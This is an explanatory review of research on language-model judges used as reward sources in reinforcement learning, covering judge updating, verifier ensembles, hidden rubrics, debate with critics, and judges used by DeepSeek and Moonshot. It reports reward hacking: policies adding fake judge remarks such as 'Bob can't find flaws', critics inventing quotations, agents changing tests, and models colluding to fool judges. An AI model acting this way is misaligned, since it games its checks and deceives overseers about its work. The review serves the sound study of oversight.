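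Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, updated the judge during the run. One policy, Qwen3-8B, wrote short stories. Another, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote plans for experiments in AI alignment. In each case the judge started as a copy of the policy, and a much stronger Claude Opus model stood in for a human expert. The researchers first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which raised its rating by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured what share of this gain cheaper methods could recover:

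| Judge | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the starting policy, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| The same with a rubric, rewritten after new expert feedback | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Fine-tuned repeatedly, fewer expert verdicts | about 80% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned repeatedly, more expert verdicts | 100% | 100% |

The figures for the judge that was never updated are generous, because Ye and Benton used the expert to detect when the policy began to get worse and took the result from just before then. Rewriting the rubric helped little after the first time. Once the policy had trained against a judge, new instructions no longer corrected that judge well enough. Reward hacking was also hard to undo once it had set in, so the judge has to be updated early.

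The expert's written reasons mattered more than its scores. When the judge was trained only to predict the scores, using as many expert verdicts as the most expensive version, the policy began to exploit it within 200 steps of every update. A judge trained only on the reasons did as well as one trained on both.

The judge in the first row had no training on expert feedback, so the table doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the first fine-tuning and how much from later updates. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, but the difference between 8% and 80% is far larger than the variation they saw between runs.

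### What more computation per verdict buys

A developer without new labels can still run the same judge more than once. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepSeek-GRM, a judge built for this purpose from a Gemma 2 model with 27 billion parameters. The judge writes its own principles for judging a request, applies them to each answer and gives scores from 1 to 10. The researchers sample up to 32 verdicts and add up the scores. The total has a finer scale than a single score, so it can separate two answers that would both usually get a 7. Another model, trained to recognise bad verdicts, filters them out before the scores are added up.

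On benchmarks with fixed answers, repeated sampling improved the judge more than switching to a larger model, even one with 671 billion parameters. But generating more text was not enough by itself. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o was right 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% with principles it had written itself. Its accuracy rose to 77.8% when Liu and colleagues kept only the principles that had led to correct verdicts, but they needed to know the correct verdicts to select those principles.

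Majority voting reduces a judge's random errors but makes its consistent ones more frequent. If a judge accepts a certain wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority of nine verdicts will accept it 73% of the time. Training pushes a policy toward answers that the judge tends to accept, so repeated verdicts from one judge offer limited protection against reward hacking.

Combining different judges can do more. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers per question, and 33 judges and reward models with up to 72 billion parameters scored them. Their method, Weaver, weights each judge by its estimated accuracy and picks the answer with the best combined score. Averaged over four sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, the results were:

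| How the answer was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Plain average of ten top-ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer (majority voting) | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection | 91.9% |

Weaver estimates accuracy mainly from how often the judges agree. In a simple case, half the answers are right and each judge errs equally often on right and wrong ones. If judges i and j have accuracies a_i and a_j and make independent errors, they agree on a share A of the answers given by

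2A − 1 = (2a_i − 1)(2a_j − 1)

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the answers, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. If all three judges do better than chance, only accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, respectively, fit these figures. A developer can therefore identify judge 1 as the best without knowing any of the correct answers.

The calculation goes badly wrong if the judges share errors. If judges 2 and 3 made many of the same mistakes and agreed on 80% of the answers instead of 62%, the formula would put the three judges' accuracies at 75%, 97% and 82%, so judge 1, the best, would appear to be the worst. Saad-Falcon and colleagues saw diminishing returns from adding judges, partly because the judges shared errors on hard questions. They also use correct labels for about 1% of the data to estimate the share of answers that are correct.

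Running 33 judges takes a lot of computation, so the team trained a model with 400 million parameters to imitate their combined score. This model kept about 98% of the accuracy and used a tiny fraction of the computation for judging. But the answers it judged came from a model that had not trained against any of these judges, and a policy trained against such a small judge might quickly find ways to fool it.

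### When verification costs more than it gains

Comparisons between judging and majority voting often leave out the cost of the verdicts. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, included it. If a model writes S solutions and checks each one V times, and one check is λ times as long as a solution, the total cost in units of one solution is

C = S(1 + λV)

In the main experiment, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters both wrote and checked the solutions, with λ = 2. Checking a solution 32 times then takes 64 times as much computation as writing it. With the computation needed to write two solutions and check each 32 times, the model could instead write 130 solutions and choose the most common answer.

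On the MATH collection, verification needed eight times as much computation as majority voting to match its accuracy, and 128 times as much to beat its best result by 3.8%. In similar tests, two other models needed 4 times and 64 times as much computation for verification to match majority voting. Verification was more worthwhile on harder problems, where the most common answer is often wrong. On a set of competition problems, its success rate was almost double that of majority voting, but it used 256 times as much computation. Training the model to verify reduced the computation needed by a factor of up to 16.

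These experiments are about choosing an answer for a user. The trade-off is different in training, where GRPO already samples several answers per problem, so majority voting would add almost no computation. But as Hwang and Hwang showed, a policy that is rewarded for agreeing with itself can settle on whatever answer was most probable at first. Voting also requires short answers that a program can compare, which rules out proofs, stories and research plans. For such tasks, a developer may have to use the extra computation for a judge's verdicts. If the judge checked each answer 32 times, and each check was twice as long as the answer, the judge would use more than 98% of the computation for producing and scoring answers.

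Whitehouse and colleagues measured how extra judging affects training, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model as both policy and judge. The policy's win rate on the difficult requests of the Arena-Hard benchmark was 5.3% when the judge scored answers one at a time, 8.5% when it compared every pair, and 10.1% when it compared every group of three. On creative writing, the win rate rose from 12.4% to 14.7% with pairs but fell to 13.1% with groups of three. Comparing answers seems worth the extra computation, at least for pairs.

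### Where new labels come from

More computation can make better use of what a judge already knows, but a judge needs labels to learn what it doesn't know. The sources of labels in these studies were:

| Study | Source of the labels |
|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Mathematicians, then repeated verdicts from the model's own verifier and meta-verifier |
| Li and colleagues | An outside reward model and the scoring rules of the simulated tasks |
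| Chen and colleagues | Success or failure on benchmark tasks |
| Whitehouse and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model than the policy |
| Ye and Benton | Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, in place of human experts |
| Liu and colleagues | Existing comparisons with a known best answer |
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues | Agreement among 33 judges, plus correct labels for about 1% of the data |
| Singhi and colleagues | GPT-4o with the correct solution in its prompt |

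A stronger teacher is the most convenient source, but a developer training the most capable model has none. The results from Meta and from Ye and Benton therefore apply directly only to smaller models. A frontier developer would have to replace the teacher with human experts, which would be expensive. Ye and Benton's lightest fine-tuning schedule needed 3,000 expert verdicts at the start and 1,500 more for each update, or 6,000 for a run with two updates. The experts who marked olympiad solutions for Pandit and colleagues took about two and a half hours per solution. At that rate, 6,000 verdicts would take 15,000 hours, although stories and short plans should be quicker to judge.

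Task outcomes do not become less reliable just because the policy becomes more capable, though a policy may still find flaws in the scoring. However, they are available mainly for tasks where developers least need a judge. A judge could learn from tasks with automatic checks and then score tasks without them, but the evidence that this works is weak. In Lu and colleagues' runs, a model trained on checkable problems and its own scores judged open-ended answers only slightly better than its base model did.

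Human experts can still judge a policy's work after it has overtaken them at the task. The model scored 28 points higher than the best human on the Putnam, but mathematicians could still grade its proofs because grading only requires following a proof and finding its flaws. It is uncertain how long this will last, especially for work much longer than a competition proof.

DeepSeek's automatic labeling requires neither a stronger model nor continuing human work, and it covers proofs, whose correctness cannot be judged from a task outcome. It turns many slow verdicts into training data for a faster judge, and this can continue as long as extra attempts uncover real flaws. Two rounds without human labels are promising, but too few to show whether undetected flaws build up over time. The verifier's own verdicts cannot be used to measure this, because proofs with undetected flaws are ones that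 passed all its checks.

Experts could estimate the error rate by grading a random sample of the proofs that the procedure labelled as correct. If they graded 200 such proofs and found flaws in ten, the error rate would be about 5%, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Repeating this every round would show whether the rate is rising and take far less expert time than labelling all the training data.

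## Experiments that give the judge hidden information or an opposing model

A judge can have an advantage over a more capable policy even without new labels or a stronger teacher. It may have information about a particular answer that the policy lacks, just as an examiner with the answer key can mark a test that they would fail without it. It can also get help from a model that looks for mistakes in the policy's answers. This model can be as capable as the policy because it can be a copy of the policy.

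### A judge that sees what the policy cannot

Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, used about 100,000 scientific and technical documents from a US government collection. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b read the documents and wrote questions about them, each with a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, sees only the question. The frozen judge, gpt-oss-20b, also sees the source passage and the rubric. If criterion j is worth w_j points and the judge awards s_j of them, the reward is

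r = (s₁ + s₂ + …)/(w₁ + w₂ + …)

An answer that earns 4, 1 and 0 points on criteria worth 4, 3 and 3 has 5 of 10 points, so its reward is 0.5. GRPO compares 32 answers to each question, and partial credit lets it learn from differences between them even if none is complete. The larger model writes each rubric once, while the smaller judge gives 2,048 verdicts per training step.

Splitting the verdict into criteria also reduces random error. If the errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, the variance of the total error is the variance for one criterion multiplied by (w₁² + w₂² + …)/(w₁ + w₂ + …)². This factor is 0.2 for five equal criteria and 0.26 for criteria worth 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 points. Errors the judge makes in the same direction on every criterion do not cancel, and a policy can learn to exploit them.

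| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out questions, share of rubric points | 26.1% | 71.7% |
| GSM8K | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Main (graduate-level science) | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (a harder selection) | 24.2% | 32.3% |

Training with the judge's rewards raised the share of rubric points to 71.7%, while ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers from the same documents raised it only to 41.8%. But the same judge also scored the answers to the held-out questions, so some of the rise to 71.7% may be reward hacking. The other four tests do not depend on the judge. On GPQA, where each question has four options, the model started at the level of guessing, and it may have gained partly by following the test format better. All the results come from a single run.

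The run is weak evidence that hidden information can make up for a negative capability gap, because the judge was not clearly weaker than the policy. Bhattarai and colleagues also did not separate the effect of the hidden passage from the effects of the rubric or the training method.

### How much a reference answer helps

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measures how extra information changes a judge's accuracy when the answers it grades stay the same. On questions with a known answer, the judge's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, was 64.5% without extra information, 85.2% with relevant background knowledge, and 91.9% with the reference answer. Part of the gain from the reference answer is almost automatic, because a right answer often repeats the reference.

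A human-written reference summary did not help the judge evaluate summaries of articles. A judge given the reference in place of the article scored 0.552, compared with 0.565 for a judge given neither. When given both, the judge relied mainly on the reference. Many different summaries of an article can be accurate, so a mismatch with one good summary is weak evidence of a mistake.

Reference answers can still help a judge with open-ended requests if it has clear instructions for using them. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models as judges on pairs of answers that people had already compared. The judges agreed with the human choice 73.7% of the time without a reference. With a reference answer from GPT-4o, they agreed 74.0% of the time under an older prompt and 79.1% under a prompt that explained how to compare the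 answers with the reference.

Shi and colleagues then had two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters judge their own answers during training, using references from DeepSeek-V3. On average, the models scored 5.3 points higher on AlpacaEval and 3.6 points higher on Arena-Hard than when they judged without references. The policy had already trained on these references, so they were not hidden, and they came from a much stronger model. A frontier developer could instead use human-written references, which improved GPT-4o as a judge.

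A correct reference helps only if the judge follows it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced references with ones that contradicted what the judges had learned in training, and the judges often failed to grade answers by the reference they were given. An older judge could make the same mistake with a newer policy, for instance by rejecting a correct answer about something that changed after the judge was trained.

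In Zhou's experiments, the remedy that worked was to have a judge without a reference solve the problem first and use its own answer as the reference. Adding judges was much less effective. When an answer had to convince judges from three model families, the panel still accepted 55% of the wrong ones. Zhou also proves that a judge that solves the problem independently and accepts only matching answers can accept a wrong answer only when its own solution is wrong too. A judge that solves 93% of the problems therefore accepts at most 7% of the wrong answers, but one that solves 30% could accept up to 70%. This protection weakens as the policy moves on to problems that the judge cannot solve.

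### Policies can exploit hidden rubrics

A policy can still learn what rubrics usually reward when its own rubric is hidden. The policies that Mahmoud and colleagues trained never saw their rubrics, yet they exploited the weaker judge more and more. The researchers sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by cause. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer hadn't stated, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the required one. A policy can benefit from all three mistakes by covering many relevant topics without being precise about any of them.

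The hidden rubric did make it possible to detect when training had stopped helping. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write ten answers, and compared how probable those answers were with and without the rubric. As the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it, the two probabilities move closer together. Within each run, this measure closely followed the reward from the panel of stronger judges, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. In the runs with the weak judge, the measure stopped improving midway, while the training reward continued to rise. A developer could use the measure to decide when to stop training, without a stronger judge.

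### Which tasks come with hidden information

Hidden information is easiest to obtain when someone has solved the task before. Developers can turn textbooks, technical reports and examination papers into questions and keep the answers for the judge. They can also plant a bug in a program and tell only the judge where it is. Bhattarai and colleagues suggest medicine, law and code review as further uses, but in those fields the model being trained often needs the same material as the judge. A model can't summarise a patient's chart without reading it, so only a rubric or an expert's summary could be hidden from it.

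The method is poorly suited to fiction and other work whose quality is hard to divide into criteria, and to new research, where nobody has the answer yet. It can also hold back the policy, because a judge that follows the document will mark down a solution that is better than the one in the document. For work beyond what people have already done, the judge needs help from something that can examine the new answer itself.

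### Training against an opponent

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 to train models by having them debate each other in front of a judge. Early experiments often gave the debaters more information than the judge. For example, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained models to argue about a text that the judge could not read. Debate may have helped the judge in that experiment simply because the debaters passed on evidence from the text.

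In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the judge sees the same problem as the policy. The problems resemble those of the AIME mathematics competition, and half of them were reserved for testing. The frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solves about 66% of them, and the policy, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, soon overtakes it. In the main debate runs, each training example has four steps:

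1. The policy reasons in private and writes a solution for the judge.
2. A critic, which is the same network with a different prompt, reads the solution and writes a short critique of it.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The share of votes that accept the answer, r, is the reward for the solution. The critic's reward is 1 − r.

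If six of the eight votes accept the answer, the solution gets a reward of 0.75 and the critique 0.25. Both rewards train the shared network. The baseline has no critic, and the judge sees only the problem and the solution. The researchers used ground truth to measure the results and to train a separate comparison run, but not to train the debate or baseline runs.

Kenton and colleagues explain in their blog post that developers would use only the model's solutions after training. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the truth. It is therefore acceptable for the critic to mislead the judge, as long as the training still improves the solutions.

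To track the judge, Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for guessing. If TP and FN are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN the numbers of wrong ones, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN)/√((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

In an invented example, a judge grades 70 right and 30 wrong answers. It accepts 63 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.58. Training then makes the wrong answers more convincing, and the judge accepts 69 right and 25 wrong ones. The average reward rises from 0.73 to 0.94, but the MCC falls to 0.29.

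### What happened without a critic

In the baseline run, the reward rose throughout, while the judge's MCC fell and the policy's accuracy peaked and then declined. The policy learned to add comments to its solutions, written as if by the judge or an imaginary opponent. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

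In one of the problems, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a pile one at a time, and a secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is already done by lunch, and the problem asks in how many orders the secretary could type the remaining letters after lunch. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 may already be done, or may arrive after the secretary has typed other letters that afternoon. The policy answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 would always be the first one typed after lunch. It also added remarks such as "Bob can't find flaws", although no one called Bob took part. The judge repeated the faulty argument and accepted the answer.

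Learning to fool the judge also seems to carry over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the run with ground truth as the reward did much worse on held-out problems, while the baseline's reward on held-out problems fell less. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes the same exploitable errors on many problems, while each problem may need different mathematics. If so, even a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could affect the policy's behaviour on many others.

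Two simpler changes did not help. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, although such comparisons had produced better policies in Whitehouse and colleagues' experiments. Making the policy write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper.

### What the critic changed

With a critic, the judge's MCC remained stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. The highest accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% with ground truth as the reward. Debate therefore recovered

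(74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1/4.7 = 45%

of the accuracy that the baseline lost by relying on a judge. This percentage is uncertain, partly because only one run used ground truth. If that run's true peak were at the lower end of its interval, 75.9%, the share would be about 65%.

The stability matters more than the two extra points. The researchers could find the baseline's peak only because they had ground truth. Without ground truth, a developer would not know when to stop training and could easily go past the peak.

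Some of the stability may come from slower learning. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. A policy that changes more slowly takes longer to learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. However, the debate runs plateaued about 40% of the way through training, which left the remaining 60% for a decline to appear.

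Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the critic could overcome bad instructions. They told the policy to write convincing solutions with wrong final answers. Accuracy started much lower, but the policy soon learned during training to ignore the instruction, and accuracy peaked at about the same level as before, with or without a critic. This is a mild test, because a prompt is much easier to override than a goal the model has learned.

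### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and capping its replies at fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. With this judge, they compared the baseline, the debate with one critique, and a longer debate in which the policy could reply to the critique. Both the judge's MCC and the policy's accuracy held up best in the longer debate and worst in the baseline.

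The weakened judge with a critique and a reply led to almost the same accuracy as the normal judge with only a critique. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but fell at about the same rate. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, adding the reply had no benefit. More argument therefore seems to help mainly when the judge cannot work out the answer alone.

The arguments were often poor. Against the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the policy had misread the problem. When the policy could reply, it used bold type, capital letters and accusations. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics after the reply than after the critique alone.

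### How the critic hacks the judge

The critic earns a reward when the judge rejects the solution, even if the solution is correct. A critic prompted to confirm correct solutions often did so early in training, but later it rarely did, and it behaved the same way as a critic prompted only to find fault.

Without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, and the policy's accuracy collapsed. A likely reason is that the reward no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. For example, if right solutions earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.5, and the critic lowers both by 0.3, right solutions still earn 0.4 more, so training can still favour them. But if the critic drives both to zero, the policy has no difference in reward to learn from.

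Kenton and colleagues contained the problem by setting limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing players who exceeded them. Accuracy was similar under all three limits, though the critic was more aggressive at 150 words and sometimes dominated. They consider hacking by the critic the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. But a word limit that prevents bluster also rules out the long explanation that may be needed to show a subtle error in a long piece of work.

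A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem. They trained a Qwen3 policy with 30 billion parameters on easier mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a longer version of the debate, the critic learned to agree at first and then condemn the solution in its final turn, when the policy could no longer reply. The policy's accuracy still rose, and with the weaker judge it rose more than it did without a critic. So a judge's verdicts can get worse overall and still favour correct answers enough for the policy to improve.

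Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the studies partly to the problems each one used. Wells's policy could already solve most of its problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by limiting how long it could reason. The Gemini policy still had to learn both to solve its problems and to criticise solutions.

### Does the critic have to learn too?

Kenton and colleagues also tried critics that did not change during training. In preliminary runs, these critics did no better than the baseline and sometimes did worse. They conclude that the critic must train along with the policy.

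Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reached a different result without training any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged every combination. The researchers then used selection to imitate training. To represent a better-trained policy, they drew ten solutions and kept the one the judge rated highest. To represent a better-trained critic, they drew ten critiques and kept the most damaging.

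On programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic raised the judge's ratings but lowered accuracy. Adding a critique removed this effect. Selecting the most damaging critique instead of a random one made almost no further difference to accuracy on programming problems, visual puzzles or formal proofs. A reply from the policy helped on the programming problems and visual puzzles but hurt on the proofs.

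Both results may be right. Selection can only choose among answers that the model already writes, and a trick that works on one question does not carry over to the next. A fixed critic may catch most of the errors in such answers. Over a long training run, the policy can learn to write errors that the fixed critic misses, and only a critic that also learns might come to catch them. Neither result is firm, though, because Arcadia Alignment tested only 28 questions in its main experiments and Kenton's runs with fixed critics were preliminary.

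### When a judge can use a critique

Finding a real error does not help if the judge does not understand the critic's objection. Kenton and colleagues saw this when they trained a critic using ground truth and kept the solutions fixed. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when its reward depended on its own verdict, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth.

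In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critique helps. They trained no models. A stronger model solved a task, and a second copy of it acted as the critic, deciding whether the solution was right and explaining why. The critic was free to agree with the solution. A weaker model from the same developer then gave the verdict.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the same researchers added mathematics problems. These are the judges' macro F1 scores on the solution alone and with one critique:

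| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Solution alone | With a critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 |
| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.846 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | 0.789 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 |
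| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.709 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The critique clearly helped in four of the eight pairings, compared with showing the judge the solution alone. Elasky and colleagues count five because they compare debate with a format in which the solver defends its own solution, and that defence sometimes made the judge worse. The solution alone is the more relevant comparison for training, since this is what the judge sees in Kenton's baseline.

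Elasky and colleagues analysed the first five pairings in more detail and found that critiques helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. When gpt-oss-20b gave a correct verdict on a program, it had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. With a critic, it mostly summarised the arguments instead. All five stronger models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this generation–verification gap did not predict which critiques would help.

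Even the judges that benefited from the critic relied heavily on it. In the Qwen3.5-122B pairing, Elasky and colleagues found that the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Part of the difference arises because the critic is more often wrong on hard questions. But a judge that mostly repeats the critic's verdict would risk being misled by a critic trained to win. This reliance is why one reader of the post objected that the setup is really a grader with extra help rather than a debate.

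Replies after the first critique made almost no difference in these tests. Kenton's normal judge did not need them either, but the weakened judge did. Replies may therefore help only after training has made the critic misleading, when the policy needs to defend a correct solution.

### Can an improving opponent replace a capability gap?

A judge has to find possible errors and then decide whether they are real. The critic can do most of the searching, and because it shares the policy's weights, it keeps up as the policy improves. The critic can even be more useful when the judge is weaker than the policy. In Elasky's tests, Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%, and this pairing gained almost 18 points from a critique. But the critic also shares the policy's blind spots, so both may miss the same errors.

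The judge must still decide whether an objection is valid, and improving the critic does not make the judge better at this. A more capable critic may make the decision harder, since it can also invent more convincing objections. The weakest judges in Elasky's tests gained little or nothing from a critique, and Kenton's weakened judge lost reliability sooner than the normal one even with a critic.

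The evidence so far suggests that an opponent slows the effects of the judge losing its capability lead and makes a moderate deficit tolerable, but does not remove the need for a capable judge. At its peak, Kenton's policy was only about eight percentage points better than its judge at solving the problems. The critic also seems to have stopped improving after about a quarter of the run, and the policy after about 40%. The later stability therefore shows that the critic and the policy could stay in balance, but not that the critic could keep up with a policy that continued to improve. A run in which the policy ends far ahead of its judge would be a much stronger test.

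Debate also requires the two roles to compete. Kenton and colleagues warn that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge. They expect training to prevent this if it starts from a model that is not yet trying to fool the judge, because each role then gains by exposing the other.

It is also uncertain how well debate works outside mathematics, programming and puzzles. A critic can point a weaker judge to a faulty line in a calculation, but whether a research plan is flawed may be a matter of judgment, with plausible arguments on both sides. Kenton and colleagues suggest studying such tasks with smaller models and using a stronger judge in place of ground truth. But a policy could fool the stronger judge too, as Liu and colleagues' Llama policy did, so people would still have to check some answers.

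## What developers report about the judges of large models

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese companies that publish the weights of their models, have described the judges they use in training. Their models have hundreds of billions to trillions of parameters, far more than most of the policies in the experiments above. But the companies mainly describe their training methods, and a method that produced a good model may still have used a poor judge. The companies may also have measured more than they have published.

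### DeepSeek-V4 scores its own answers

For tasks that a program can't check, developers have traditionally collected many human ratings and used them to train a separate reward model that outputs only a score. For V4, DeepSeek instead used the policy network, the model being trained, to score answers against rubrics. DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning both to answer and to judge.

DeepSeek gives two reasons for this design in *DeepSeek-V4*. The judge can use the policy's full reasoning ability, which DeepSeek says makes its scores robust. It also needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, because it can generalise from them.

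The description of the judge contains no figures to support either reason and no comparison with a separate judge. The closest published comparison is by Lu and colleagues, whose much smaller self-judging models did only slightly better than models with a frozen judge.

DeepSeek estimates that V4's reasoning is three to six months behind the best closed models. More capable judges therefore existed, at least in principle, though other companies controlled access to them.

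### Kimi K2 anchors its judgments to checkable tasks

Kimi K2, a Moonshot model with about one trillion parameters, also judges its own answers to open-ended requests. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. Before reinforcement learning, the model learns to judge from public and in-house preference data.
2. During reinforcement learning, it writes several answers to each open-ended prompt.
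3. The same model compares the answers two at a time against a set of rubrics and ranks them. The ranking provides the reward.
4. The model also attempts tasks with checkable answers, and Moonshot uses these attempts to keep updating the judge.

The description doesn't specify how the update in step 4 works, but checkable tasks can provide pairs of solutions for training the judge. For example, if the policy writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem and three are right, there are 3 × 5 = 15 pairs with one right and one wrong solution. The known answer shows which solution the judge should prefer in each pair. Because the solutions come from the current policy, the judge keeps seeing the policy's latest mistakes.

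Moonshot expects the judge's improvement on such tasks to carry over to tasks like creative writing. The experiments by Lu and colleagues support this only modestly, because their model got most of its skill as a judge from labelled preferences. Kimi K2 also learns from labelled preferences in step 1, so it is uncertain how much the later updates add.

Ranking the answers prevents the "always-yes collapse" described in *Soft-SVeRL*, because a judge can't rank every answer first. But the judge can still come to rank the wrong answers higher, for example because of their style.

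### Rules against known tricks

Some of Kimi K2's rubrics describe general qualities, such as clarity and a natural conversational tone. Moonshot's staff wrote others for particular kinds of request. A third set is meant to eliminate reward hacking, and it forbids answers from opening with praise for the user or explaining why the answer is good. The rule against such explanations would count against remarks like "Bob can't find flaws", which Google DeepMind's policy added to its solutions.

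Moonshot warns that the model may sometimes sound more certain than it should, because the rules discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong" and the rubrics favour clear, decisive answers. Updating the judge on checkable tasks is unlikely to correct this, because a mathematics problem with one right answer gives little reason to express doubt. A flaw in the rubric can therefore persist even if the judge keeps up with the policy.

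Kimi K2's results suggest that any reward hacking did not ruin the model. In July 2025 it ranked fifth overall and first among open models on a public leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 blind votes by users. These votes are better evidence than its 85.0% win rate on Arena-Hard's creative-writing questions. The grader there is a language model, which can be fooled, as happened with Liu and colleagues' Llama policy. But users may also prefer confident answers, and their votes reflect the whole training process, not only the judge.

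### A predecessor as judge

Moonshot used Kimi K2 as a judge again when it trained the next version, K2.5. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), K2 checked K2.5's answers to artificially generated visual puzzles. Moonshot had built K2.5 from a nearly finished checkpoint of K2's base model and trained it on about 15 trillion more tokens (pieces of words or images), so the judge was likely to share some of the newer model's misconceptions.

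This may matter little for puzzles. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 on text, so the judge probably compared K2.5's answers with solutions recorded when the puzzles were generated, rather than solving the puzzles from the pictures. If so, judging was easy because the judge had solutions the policy couldn't see, and it would stay easy even if the policy became much better at puzzles. A judge of essays or research plans has no such solutions to compare against.

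Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect current models to be used more generally to provide rewards for the next generation. They call this their best guess about future development, and it doesn't describe how Google trains its models today. Their main reason is that an AI agent's attempt at a single task can run to millions of tokens, far too many for people to judge quickly. Even in programming, tests don't cover everything that matters, such as whether other people can maintain the code. They think people should design the rules of the debate and audit the results instead of scoring answers themselves.

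The same team suspects that a model trained hard against any fixed source of reward will find and exploit the source's flaws, however intelligent the source is, unless something in the training process prevents this. Their experiments used mathematics problems and a fairly weak judge, so they provide little direct evidence about very capable judges. If the team is right, using a better predecessor as the judge would delay the problem, but developers would still need to update the judge, give it an opponent or stop training early.

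Kenton and colleagues also worry about what a policy learns from undeserved rewards. A programming agent might find that it can change the tests instead of fixing the code. If training often rewards this, the model could learn to treat any means as acceptable, which could affect its behaviour on other tasks.

### Judges with a narrower task

Moonshot supplements self-judging with other checks. For Kimi K2, it trained a separate judge to find sentences whose factual claims aren't supported by the material the model was given. This judge doesn't have to be as capable as the policy overall, because it only compares sentences with their sources. Moonshot describes it as effective but gives no error rate with that description. Another check is for answers that falsely state that an instruction was followed.

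One result shows the value of a Moonshot judge, though not in training. Kimi K2 solved 65.8% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt at each, and 71.6% when it made several attempts and an internal verifier chose one. The verifier could evidently tell some good repairs from bad ones. Moonshot doesn't report with this result how often at least one attempt was correct, so it is unclear how many good repairs the verifier missed.

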